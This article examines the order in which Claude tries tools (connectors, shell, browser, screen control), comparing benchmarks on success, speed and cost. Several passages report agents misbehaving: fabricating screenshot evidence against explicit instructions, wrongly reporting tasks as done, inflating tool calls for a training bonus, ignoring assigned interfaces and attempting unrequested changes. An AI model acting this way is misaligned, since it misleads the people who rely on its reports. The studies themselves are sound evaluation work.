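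Claude can also get an error when the job has succeeded. A connection might drop after Slack has posted the reply but before Claude receives the result. If Claude then repeated the job on the screen, Dana would get the same message twice. Claude can avoid this by reading the thread before it tries again with any tool.

Anthropic's clearest published fallback rule is for browsers. According to its *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, if the user's preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells them and continues with the other. If the user asked for a specific browser, Claude asks before switching. This distinction is reasonable because someone who names a browser may have a reason. For instance, the built-in browser has only the logins the user has given it, while Claude in Chrome can act through all the accounts they are signed in to.

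That rule covers an unavailable browser but not connectors. When the browser route fails during a task, Anthropic generally tells the user to fix it. Claude pauses at a login page or a CAPTCHA, a test to block automated programs, and asks the user to handle it. If a pop-up dialog blocks the page, the user closes it and tells Claude to continue. If the extension loses its connection, the user reconnects it with a command. None of these instructions involves switching to screen control, which in Claude Code can't click in the browser anyway.

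### When there is no screen to fall back on

Some sessions don't have the last step, screen control. Anthropic does not offer it in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which programmers can use to run Claude Code from a script. Sessions in the cloud run on computers other than the user's. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* describes tasks that run on Anthropic's servers, or on an organisation's own, and continue after the user closes the browser.

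These sessions need their connectors set up beforehand. In September 2026, the desktop app's button for adding connectors did not work for cloud sessions. Users choose the connectors for a routine, which is an automated task, when they create it. If they forget one, there may be nobody to add it when the routine runs.

Cowork sessions in the cloud can also use tools on the user's desktop. Screen control and the built-in browser both need the computer awake and the desktop app open. Claude in Chrome needs a link to a desktop, but the app can be closed. So if a user starts a task from a phone and their laptop then goes to sleep, Claude can lose access to both the browser and the screen. It can still use connectors that run on the service's servers, such as Slack's, but if a connector doesn't support an operation the task needs, Claude has to leave that part until the laptop wakes up.

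Claude Duet makes this order more important. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced it on 21 October as an app for phones and the web, with a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Duet watches a user's connected apps throughout the day, sends a brief each morning and keeps working on tasks when the user steps away, so it can't depend on a Mac being awake. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, a figure that doesn't show how many are connectors.

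In one example on that page, Duet has filled in a county health permit form for a café owner who is opening a new location, and it asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. This would be hard to do with connectors alone, because a county health department is unlikely to have built one. Duet may have used a browser, but the example doesn't show how it reached the form, so it is unclear what place, if any, screen control has in Duet's tool order.

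### The argument for the order

Anthropic has not set out a full argument for putting connectors first. The reasons it gives are mostly about speed and errors. A complete case would need four premises:

1. Where a connector exists, it is more reliable, faster and cheaper than the screen.
2. Claude can tell which route fits a task.
3. Much software has no connector, and screen control reaches that software well enough to be useful.
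4. People can contain the risks of each route.

Therefore, Claude should use connectors first and the screen last.

The ranking rests on the premise that connectors are more reliable, faster and cheaper than screen control. A fair test would give an agent the same tasks through a connector and through the screen. Overall success rates could mislead, because under this order Claude uses the screen mostly for software that nothing else can reach, and that software may be harder to operate. A connector may also lack one of the three advantages on a given task. For a busy Slack channel, it could use more tokens than the screen and still be the better choice if it made fewer mistakes.

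This premise supports only the two ends of the order. It gives no reason to put connectors ahead of Bash, or Bash ahead of the browser. Those rankings need separate evidence, and the GitHub case suggests some of these tools may rank about equally.

Claude can misapply the rule in two ways. If it overlooks a working connector and uses the screen instead, it wastes time and risks a misplaced click. If it sticks with a connector that lacks the needed operation, it may abandon or only partly complete a task it could have finished on the screen. To choose well, Claude has to know which services the user has connected and what each tool can do. It also has to interpret errors, since an expired token and a deliberate refusal call for different responses.

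The order includes the screen because some software has no connector. If every program had a complete connector, Anthropic could drop screen control and avoid its problems. Dropping it would also make sense if it hardly ever worked, even though much software would then be out of reach. How well it has to work depends on the task. Someone who would otherwise spend an hour copying figures between two old programs might accept a slow agent and check its work, but that would not be worthwhile for a task that takes a minute by hand.

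Risk could change the order even if connectors are better in every other way, because the most precise tool is not necessarily the safest. A connector with permission to send messages can act instantly, without opening a window where the user might notice a mistake. Screen control is slower and easier to watch, but a screenshot can expose private information unrelated to the task. If connectors turned out to be much more dangerous for some kinds of work, it might be better to try screen control first for that work, or leave it to a person.

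## Are connectors more reliable, faster and cheaper?

On its help page for Cowork, Anthropic calls connectors "the fastest and most reliable path" and gives fetching Slack messages as an example. heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* described a similar example at launch. Anthropic has rewritten parts of the page since then, but in November 2026 the page still included no times or error rates. Anthropic doesn't claim there that connectors are cheaper.

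Other people have measured success, speed and cost, but not in Cowork. They tested other agents and programs, and sometimes other companies' models, so how well their results apply here depends on how closely the routes they compared resemble connectors and screen control.

### The "50/50" figure

In MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork*, John Voorhees reported a success rate of about 50% in his test of Dispatch. VentureBeat linked that figure to screen control, but the test didn't involve screen control, which Anthropic released six days after the article came out.

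Voorhees listed 13 requests, one of which partly worked. VentureBeat counted 12, perhaps leaving that one out. Voorhees wrote that finding and summarising things on the Mac went well, but sharing them did not. An authorisation error like the one with Todoist can affect any direct link to a service.

If the test bears on the tool order at all, it supports having a fallback. A week later, Claude might have used the mouse for two of the failed requests, which were to open the Shortcuts app and to send a screenshot by iMessage.

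### MCP servers against a browser

The closest thing to a test of connectors is a study by staff at ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to run their IT departments. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on the same 729 tasks in ServiceNow's own product, GitLab (a service similar to GitHub) and ERPNext (a program for managing a business's records). One agent could only call the tools of an MCP server, another worked in a browser, and the third used a terminal to write its own requests to each program's API. After each run, a script checked the program's records or the agent's answer.

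The table shows the results with two Claude models. The last row is for an extra agent whose only tool could send any request to the API.

| Route | Sonnet 4.6: success | Sonnet 4.6: cost per task | Opus 4.6: success | Opus 4.6: cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP server | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal and API | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
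| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The MCP agent cost less than the browser agent but failed most of the tasks. The same was true with the two other models in the main test, from OpenAI and Google.

The tool-using agent often failed because the tool it needed did not exist. When asked to order an iPad Pro from ServiceNow's catalogue, it found the item but had no tool for ordering, so it opened a support ticket instead. The browser agent also failed at this task, after getting confused by the page layout. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something none of them could do, such as reading a dashboard chart.

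Leaving out the tasks without a suitable tool narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On the 444 tasks that all three agents had the means to do, Opus 4.6 succeeded 60.0% of the time with the MCP tools and 78.7% in the browser. Bechard and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to tools that were too narrow. For instance, a tool for creating an incident report might let the agent fill in only a handful of fields when the API behind it accepts dozens.

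The results of the agent with one general tool support this explanation. Without a terminal or files, it was much like an MCP agent with one very flexible tool. It did about as well as the browser agent for around 5% of the cost. A direct link to a program can therefore match the browser, but only if its makers give the agent access to enough of what the program can do.

Adding more tools doesn't guarantee better results. Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of the ServiceNow tasks with 83 narrow tools and 55.6% of the ERPNext tasks with seven general ones, which could create, read or update many types of record. On tasks that created an ERPNext record, the four models' average success rate was 64.9% through the MCP server and 63.5% in the browser. The MCP agent used about 44,000 tokens per task, compared with about 511,000 for the browser agent. Anthropic is right to put the connector first for work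 like that.

For a few tasks, the browser works better than even full access to the API. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but this feature depends on cookies in the browser. The terminal agent found what looked like the right API address and got a reply indicating success, though nothing had changed. An agent that trusted this reply would have wrongly told its user that the job was done. The terminal agent failed all of these tasks, while the browser agent succeeded at 95% of them by opening a menu and picking a name.

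Average success rates also don't show how dependable an agent is at a recurring job. The ServiceNow tasks come in 33 types with ten versions each, which differ in details such as the records involved. In the browser, Opus 4.6 got all ten versions right for 48.4% of the types, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 15.6%. The MCP agent didn't get all ten right for any type, whichever of the four models it used. Anyone using either agent for a recurring job would have had to keep checking its work.

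The MCP agent did well on another aspect of reliability, rarely trying to make changes that nobody had asked for. Bechard and colleagues measured this on tasks where the agent only had to find information. The MCP agent tried to change something in 2 of 466 runs and the terminal agent in 9 of 465. They could not count these attempts for the browser agent, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the logs as one that opens a menu.

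Claude's connectors may do better than these servers. The testers used popular open-source servers without adding tools or switching on optional ones, whereas Slack runs the server behind its own connector and added operations to it in May. The browser agent could read a page's structure as well as look at screenshots, so it is closer to the browser step in Claude's order than to screen control.

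The browser agent's lead also depends on a strong model. With two smaller models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, its success rate fell to 25.0% and 34.8%, only slightly above the MCP agent's 23.4% and 31.9%. Ready-made tools spare a weaker model much of the work of navigating a program.

### The same 440 tasks by mouse and by command

Another study, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared typed commands with screen control in the strict sense, where the agent has only screenshots. The researchers assembled 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including the sound editor Audacity, the LibreOffice programs, Zoom and Chrome. For each task, the screen agent and the command agent got the same instructions and starting point and had to pass the same checks. The screen agent could only click, drag, scroll, type and use keyboard shortcuts. The command agent had to use CLI-Anything,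 a project that gives applications sets of typed commands, and was not allowed to edit the files directly.

| Model | Screen: tasks passed | Commands: tasks passed | Screen: average time | Commands: average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 s |
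| GPT-5.5, missing commands added | not tested | 69.3% | not tested | 163 s |

The best screen agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent passed 48.2%, even though it used a newer model, GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider when the same model worked both ways, and both Claude models passed about twice as many tasks using the screen as using commands. In *MCPWorld*, a 2025 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, an agent limited to the screen also completed more tasks than one limited to MCP tools.

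The screen agent's results also varied less across the 12 task categories. GPT-5.4 passed between 42.9% and 88.2% of the tasks in each category, while GPT-5.5 with commands ranged from 9.8% for graphics debugging to 100% for game development. GPT-5.5 with commands did better than any screen agent at visual design. Many of those tasks involved shapes, labels and connecting lines, which an agent can specify exactly in a command but has to place with the mouse on the screen.

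On some tasks, every agent of one kind passed and every agent of the other kind failed. One task was to make a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io. The command agents created and labelled the pages directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project. The screen agents used Audacity's own label feature, but the command agents had no reliable way to create the labels.

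Zhou and colleagues then examined 80 failed runs by the best command agent and 80 by the best screen agent. In 75 of the command agent's failures, the main problem was a missing command or one that didn't work as described. The screen agent got the procedure wrong in 49 of its failures, for instance by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and couldn't find the right menu or setting in the other 31. The screen agent's two kinds of failure are hard to separate, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure.

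The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks in the tests. After GPT-5.5 wrote the missing ones, the command agent's pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten percentage points above the best screen agent. The 69.3% is an upper limit, because GPT-5.5 had access to the tests' checks when it wrote the commands. The command agent still got worse at spreadsheets and text documents with the added commands, and it stayed at 35.3% on web tasks, where the best screen agent passed 88.2%.

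The screen agent's problems were harder to fix. For 176 of the tasks, the testers added step-by-step instructions that named the menus and dialogs to use. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. With the instructions, the agent had less exploring to do, but it still had to carry out a long series of clicks without a serious mistake.

Like a connector, CLI-Anything's commands give the agent a fixed list of operations, and the agent is stuck if the list lacks the one it needs. But a connector such as Slack's reaches an online service through tools that the service itself maintains, whereas an outside project supplied the commands for Audacity and the other desktop programs. The study also did not allow some things Claude Code can normally do, such as writing a script to edit a spreadsheet file. The 48.2% is therefore a poor guide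 to how often Slack's connector works, but the 21-point rise shows how much missing operations can lower the success rate.

### When both routes offer the same operations

If missing operations explain most of the gap, it should nearly disappear when both routes can do exactly the same things. Aggarwal and Welleck made this comparison in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026). They built four programs for robotics and computer vision tasks, gave each a GUI and a text API with the same operations, and had Google's Gemini Flash models use both.

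The GUI and the API scored within four points of each other on these four tasks. The GUI scored higher on finding a route through a 3D scene (85.2 to 83.9) and marking parts of a 3D scan (28.1 to 26.7). The API scored higher on marking objects in a video (95.8 to 94.6) and on a task where the agent asks a guide for directions (67.4 to 63.4).

This supports the idea that coverage matters more than the type of interface. But the test favored screen control because the programs were new and built for an agent, while most software has menus designed for people. The comparison also used only some of the tasks from each competition and did not include times or costs. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to succeed equally often either way, "although efficiency may differ".

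They cite two other tests with similar results. In their own *Programming with Pixels*, which tests whether screen agents can do software engineering, the gap between agents with only a screen and those that also have API access has narrowed with successive generations of Claude. In NeoCognition's ApprenticeBench, they report that the strongest agents do at least as well through the screen as through APIs. Two years earlier, screen agents had been far behind, partly because they struggled to click precisely.

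### How good screen control has become

The usual test of screen control by itself is OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real Linux desktop. Claude scored 14.9% in October 2024, when Anthropic first offered screen control to developers. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on a revised version called OSWorld-Verified, about the same as the human score of 72.4%. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists developer-reported scores between 78.7% and 86.1% for four newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.

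*cua-speedrun* tests how quickly and cheaply screen agents work. Its September results cover 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. Claude Opus 5, on a low reasoning setting, scored 87.6% and averaged 86 seconds per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% in 90 seconds, or 91.6% in 127 seconds with more reasoning. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

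Longer jobs are still harder. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks have many more steps, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9% and took more than 20 minutes per task. With slightly less reasoning, it scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes. Every setup that used another model scored lower and ran slower than at least one GPT-6 Astra setup.

Some failures come from the software around the model. Aggarwal and colleagues found several input errors in widely used tools for screen agents and corrected them before testing. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* says that the most common cause of inaccurate clicks is sending screenshots without scaling them down first. A low score can therefore reflect a poor setup as well as a weak model.

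The OSWorld results don't compare connectors with screen control, because these agents all use the screen. But they do weaken one reason for ranking the screen last, which is that it was unreliable. In 2024, Claude failed about six OSWorld tasks out of seven, so almost any other route was worth trying first. A model that scores around 90% can reasonably use the screen for a short job when the connector lacks an operation.

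### Speed

Anthropic's claim about speed has better support than its claim about reliability. In the study of 440 tasks, every model tested both ways took less time when working by command, with savings of 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 44% for GPT-5.4. But those averages include failed runs, and the command agents failed more often, so part of the saving may come from agents giving up early.

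Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, from May 2026, reports a far bigger difference. Reflex, which makes software for building web apps, had Claude Sonnet do one task in a program for managing customers and orders: find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark their latest pending order as delivered. Claude needed eight calls and about 20 seconds through the program's API. Through screenshots and clicks, it needed 53 steps and about 17 minutes, roughly 50 times as long.

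When the screen agent had the same short instructions as the API agent, it accepted one of the four pending reviews and missed the other three, which were further down the page. A user could easily overlook that mistake. The API's reply included all four reviews. The screen agent completed the job only after Reflex wrote it a 14-step guide to the program. In this case, the API was more reliable as well as faster.

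How much time is saved seems to depend on how well the available operations fit the job. Reflex's API agent had a small set of operations that covered everything it needed, while the command agents in the 440-task study often looked for commands that didn't exist. Anthropic's claim of "seconds" is plausible for fetching Slack messages because Slack's connector has operations for exactly that.

A faster computer would do little to speed up screen control. When GPT-6 Astra worked on OSWorld tasks, the computer took only about 13 of the 90 seconds per task, and the model used most of the rest. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the computer's share to a third of a second, but the average task then took longer, 99 seconds. Screenshots arrived before programs had reacted. In one run, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another almost six seconds later.

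Agents save more time by making better use of each step. With the higher reasoning setting, Astra took 127 seconds per task when it could send several actions at once and 183 seconds when it could send only one. Its score was the same in both cases. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned more, its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds because it repeated fewer failed actions.

These results count against part of Reflex's explanation for the gap. The company argues that better models will lower the cost of each step but "will not narrow the step count", because the interface determines how many steps a job takes. The interface sets the minimum number of steps, but the model determines how many it wastes and how many actions it can safely send together, so better models should close some of the gap. They are unlikely to close all of it, since an API can return in one reply what a person would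 have to scroll through.

### Cost

The "45x" in the article's title is the ratio of input tokens, about 551,000 for the screen agent and 12,150 for the API agent. The screen agent also used about 41 times as many output tokens, so without caching discounts it would cost between 41 and 45 times as much, whatever the prices of input and output tokens.

That figure comes from one job, which the screen agent did three times and the API agent five times. The screen agent used between 407,000 and 751,000 input tokens per run. Another Reflex article, *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown*, gives 495,000 tokens for the screen agent and 12,000 for the API agent, a ratio of about 41.

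Reflex also has a commercial interest in the result. Its software includes a plugin that automatically generates an API for an app, and the company used it to build the API side of the test. Reflex has published the code and raw results, so others can check them. The screen agent used a tool called browser-use, and Anthropic's own computer use tool might have given different figures.

The 729-task study found smaller ratios across a much wider range of work. With either Claude model, using the browser cost six to seven times as much as using the MCP server, but with GPT-5.4 it cost less than twice as much. The browser cost 22 times as much as the single general API tool with Sonnet 4.6, and 16 times as much with Opus 4.6. Reflex's figure is therefore high but plausible for a job that the API covers completely.

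These are costs per attempt, and failed attempts cost money too. A fairer measure is

cost per completed task = average cost per attempt / success rate.

For Sonnet 4.6 across all 729 tasks, each completed task cost about $1.55 with the MCP server, $4.56 in the browser and $0.20 with the general API tool. On the ServiceNow tasks alone, the MCP agent's attempts cost less than the browser agent's, but so few succeeded that each completed task cost about $6.60, compared with $6.20 in the browser.

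A connector can also use more tokens than the browser when their success rates are similar. In searches of ServiceNow's knowledge base, the MCP agent had a success rate of 87.5% and the browser agent 90%, averaged over four models. The MCP agent used 391,000 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as the browser agent. Bechard and colleagues explain that the MCP agent kept calling tools because none returned the requested information.

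The choice of model can affect cost as much as the choice of route. In *cua-speedrun*, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the top OSWorld score of 91.6% for $0.11 per task, while GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71. That is about the same ratio as between the browser and the MCP server in the 729-task study. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task.

A good API can allow the use of a smaller model, which cuts the cost further. In the Reflex test, Anthropic's small model, Haiku, did the whole job through the API in under eight seconds. It couldn't do the job through the screen because it failed to produce its instructions in the format that browser-use required.

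### Which parts of the premise hold

Anthropic's order depends on a broader claim than the evidence supports. If a connector has the operation a task needs, it is usually much cheaper than the screen and often much faster. It is probably at least as reliable, but the evidence that it is more reliable is little more than Reflex's single job. If the operation is missing, the connector's speed and low price are of little use, and the screen or browser is more likely to get the task done.

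Choosing a route for each service instead of each operation would have sent Claude to the MCP server for all 330 ServiceNow tasks, including the 210 that the server had no tool for. Whether trying connectors first works in practice depends on how soon Claude notices that a tool is missing and what it does next.

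## Do models choose the right tool when they have both?

Anthropic gives no figures on how often Claude follows its tool order, so the closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers gave an agent both kinds of tool and recorded which one it used.

### OSWorld-MCP and the 36.3% figure

OSWorld-MCP takes desktop tasks from OSWorld and adds MCP tools for the programs involved, so an agent can either click or call a tool at each step. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 333 of its tasks. The tools help with 238 of these and aren't needed for the other 95.

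*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OSWorld-MCP's results as showing that even strong models called tools on only 36.3% of tasks. The figure probably doesn't show that models are reluctant to use tools, because the benchmark's "tool invocation rate" gives a model credit both for using tools where they help and for leaving them alone elsewhere. In Hu and colleagues' results, this rate never exceeds the model's success rate. One small model that almost never called a tool still had a rate of 8.4%, which is exactly the number of tasks it solved that didn't need tools, divided by all 333 tasks.

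The rate therefore seems to count only tasks that the model solved by the right kind of route. If so, a model can have a low rate because it failed many tasks, whichever route it took. On this reading, Claude 4.5 Sonnet used a tool on about 84% of the tool-friendly tasks it solved, although its overall rate was 40.2%.

### Opposite effects from the same tools

In an August 2026 study, Fan and colleagues counted tool calls. They gave 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks to two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version writes out its reasoning before acting and the other doesn't. Both ran in the same harness, the software that shows a model the screen and its tools and carries out its actions. The harness offered the mouse and keyboard alongside 18 tools chosen by a keyword search. The success rates are averages over five runs.

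| | Reasoning version | Non-reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with the screen only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Success with the screen and tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks on which it called a tool | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| The same, as a share of the 230 tasks with a suitable tool | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Tasks it wrongly reported as done | 21.7% | 33.0% |

Even the version that gained from the tools mostly did not use them. In the video player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had a suitable tool, but neither version called one. The non-reasoning version also made up tool names 97 times, all in two tasks.

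Fan and colleagues connect the opposite results to how each version chooses tools, but their figures for individual programs suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Neither version called a tool in VLC, Chrome, the image editor GIMP or the email program Thunderbird, yet those four programs account for about 45% of the reasoning version's gain and about half of the other version's loss. The researchers attribute the changes there to the altered prompt and to chance. So adding tool definitions to a small model's context may change how well it uses the screen, even if it never calls the tools.

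Calling tools more often did not guarantee better results either. The reasoning version used them most in LibreOffice's word processor and slide editor, the only two programs where its success rate fell. It may have used tools on the harder tasks, but it also gave them some wrong arguments.

### More tool use, same success rate

Fan and colleagues then tried to train the reasoning version to use tools more. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. They added a bonus to the score for each new tool call that ran successfully and did more than read data.

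Within 23 training steps, tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but success did not rise. Among 48 tasks kept out of training, the model passed none that it had previously failed.

Almost all the calls ran without an error, but many didn't do what the task required. All 23 attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace and all 16 file conversions failed in this way. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing, so the model had little reason to check. A connector can mislead Claude in the same way if it's built to report success whenever a call runs without an error.

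Adding documentation about the tools to the prompt had a similar effect. The model called the suggested tools three times as often, but its accuracy stayed the same. This experiment is the closest of these to giving a model a written order of preference for its tools.

Both versions are small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their tendency to avoid tools is therefore weak evidence about Claude.

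### Results for Claude

Two studies tested Claude models that had another route as well as the screen. The scores for the two older models come from Hu and colleagues. The Claude Opus 5 scores come from *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 82 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and gave partial credit, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Added route | Score, screen only | Score, both | Steps, screen only | Steps, both |
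| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | MCP tools | 47.7% | 43.5% | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | MCP tools | 61.9% | 48.4% | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shell commands | 60.7% | 65.7% | 103.1 | 61.6 |

The drops for the older models may be partly due to differences between the tests. Hu and colleagues themselves ran the Claude models with tools, but they took the screen-only scores from runs published by OSWorld. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSWorld-MCP's own comparison showed a small gain from adding tools, from 40.1% to 43.3%.

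Shell access also used to lower scores. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave it to four agents with no special training for it, and their success rates on OSWorld fell by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. But all four models that Zhou and colleagues tested with and without a shell did better with one. Claude Opus 5 gained the least, 5 points, and GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, 26. Newer models seem much better at using a second route, although the two studies used different tasks and agent programs.

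Claude's mistakes also differ from those of the small Qwen models. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 4.3 tool calls on the tool-friendly tasks it solved and 5.4 on those it failed. It averaged 2.9 even on solved tasks that didn't need tools. Hu and colleagues describe this as overuse, in which a model stops using the screen too early or calls a tool before it has the information it needs.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), which tested agents that are now old, found similar errors in how they handled tasks set by ordinary users. Agents with tools often did worse than their benchmark scores suggested because they chose the wrong tool or used it badly.

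If newer Claude models still overuse tools, an instruction to try connectors first would reinforce that tendency. They would then be more likely to stick with a connector that lacks the right operation than to overlook one that works. The Opus 5 result makes this less worrying, but that test added a shell, not connectors.

### Work that needs both routes

Most of these tasks can be done by either route, so a poor choice often slows the model down without making it fail. WeaveBench contains 114 tasks that require both routes. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of them with only the screen, 3.5% with only commands and code, and 35.1% with all of these. It did best inside Claude Code, where it passed 41.2%.

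In one task, the agent had to make 12 settings on a Linux desktop match a policy and provide screenshots as evidence. It read the settings by command and found that 10 were wrong. It changed one in an on-screen settings editor, then checked by command that the change had taken effect. It decided that clicking through the rest would be wasteful, so it set them by command and reopened the editor to capture the final state.

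Here the agent needed the screen mainly because the task required screenshots. Commands could have confirmed the values. Another of Li and colleagues' examples has a more practical reason for using both. The agent sees a spike in errors on a website's dashboard and edits the web server's configuration file. It then returns to the dashboard to check whether the errors have stopped, because rereading the file would confirm only that the edit was saved.

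Anthropic's order works for jobs like this if Claude applies it to each operation. If Claude chose one route for the whole task, it might make the change by command and never look at the result. Fan and colleagues tested leaving out the screenshot that normally follows a successful tool call. Doing only this saved no tokens, because the runs became slightly longer, and it could remove the only sign that a call had changed nothing.

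An agent may also need to switch from screen control back to a shell command. While filling in an insurance form, Opus 4.7 found that its typing tool couldn't enter a name in Chinese characters. Pasting the name failed too, so it used a shell command to operate the keyboard and then returned to clicking. Anthropic's published orders for trying tools describe only moves towards screen control.

An agent asked for visual proof of its work may fabricate it. Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failed runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In 17.6% of them, the main fault was that the agent drew an image instead of capturing one from the real program. The agents had been explicitly told not to do this, and they would have lost only part of the score by leaving the image out. Someone who needs to know that a change worked should look at the app itself, or have separate software take the screenshot.

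The researchers also read 39 runs closely and found that some agents didn't use the screen tools because they preferred the shell. GPT-5.5 took most of its screenshots through shell commands, though it had a dedicated screenshot tool.

### Agents that leave their assigned route

A preference for the shell can also lead an agent to avoid MCP. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, August 2026) compared MCP with typed commands across seven agent programs, including Claude Code, and five models. In each run, the agent had to find a GitHub issue, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

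The researchers found that agents "frequently ignored the interface they were assigned". In the MCP runs, they had to remove the login details for GitHub's command-line program so that any attempt to use it would fail visibly. The command-line runs had no MCP server attached, so the agents presumably switched from MCP to the shell. For Claude Code, that would mean skipping the first option in Anthropic's order and using the second.

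On this job, skipping MCP would have done little harm. Among the five programs that support MCP, three of 19 runs failed with it and three of 19 failed without it. The two programs that don't support MCP completed all eight of their runs. Token use varied too much to show which route was more efficient. In 13 direct comparisons, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as commands, with a median of 0.93. Claude Code used 43% fewer tokens with MCP, but that figure is based on just five completed runs.

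These results support the suspicion that connectors and the shell rank about equally for GitHub. They don't extend to services without a good command-line program, where an agent that ignores the connector may resort to screen control.

The agent program affected token use more than the interface did. Tokens per completed job varied about 20-fold across the seven programs. In WeaveBench, the program also affected success. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while GPT-5.5 passed 14.9% in Claude Code and 35.1% in Codex CLI. A model's skill at combining routes in one program may therefore not carry over to another, and none of these studies tested Cowork.

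### The case for a stated order

A stated order has practical advantages over leaving the choice to the model. Users can read it and roughly predict what Claude will do. Anthropic can revise it without training a new model, and it applies to new connectors immediately.

A crude order can also do little harm when both routes work. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt OSWorld tasks using only a shell and code, without seeing the screen, and then using only the screen. It succeeded on 79.1% of tasks in 14.3 steps without the screen, and on 77.3% in 29.0 steps with it. Unlike the command agents in the 440-task study, GPT-5.5 could write whatever code it needed. When an agent has that freedom, a rule that favours the shorter route saves time with little or no drop in success rate.

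An instruction to try tools in a set order works least well for exceptions, because it can't list every operation that a connector lacks or every case where a tool reports success without doing the job.

### Training the model to choose

Developers can instead train a model to choose between tools and the screen at each step. For ToolCUA, Hu and colleagues started with 10,000 recordings of agents working through the screen. They used another model to invent tools that could have done parts of the work, then replaced some of the clicks with tool calls. Where they kept the clicks, they removed the corresponding tool from the list. The training therefore included cases where a tool was missing and the model had to use the screen, the situation Anthropic's order of preference covers least clearly.

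Reinforcement learning came next, and it gave successful runs extra reward for using tools on tasks labelled as suited to them or avoiding tools on tasks labelled as unsuited. Shorter runs also received more reward. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% with both tools and screen control, compared with 42.9% with screen control alone, and its average number of steps fell from 19.4 to 14.9 when it had both. It made almost no tool calls on tasks that didn't need them.

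HybridCUA applies a similar method to the screen and the shell. Its starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 38.8% to 18.4% on OSWorld when it was first given a shell. After training on both, it reached 53.6%, compared with 50.4% for a version trained to use only the screen. The model trained on both also learned to match the tool to the task, using commands for 85.8% of the steps that edited content and the screen for 58.4% of those that adjusted positions or layout.

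The best argument for training is that a model can learn exceptions nobody has written down. But when Chen and colleagues removed the reward for choosing the right route from HybridCUA's training, accuracy barely changed and the runs became longer. As in the spreadsheet experiment, choosing the right tool and using it well were separate skills.

Training also requires deciding which route is right, which isn't always obvious. Hu and colleagues labelled tasks by comparing success rates with and without tools. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 tasks labelled as not needing tools and agreed with only 80% of the labels. Both models also learned mainly from common desktop programs, whereas a Claude user may have connected a service that wasn't in any training task.

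### Mixing routes in one program

OpenGCUA, from another team at Alibaba, lets the model write a short program at each step. The program can click, run shell commands, call APIs and use the result of one action to decide on the next. In one task, GPT-6 Astra clicked a button in a spreadsheet to generate contracts, checked the resulting files, and clicked a second button to create email drafts only after they passed. In another, it compared an email draft with a saved copy and clicked "Send" only if they matched.

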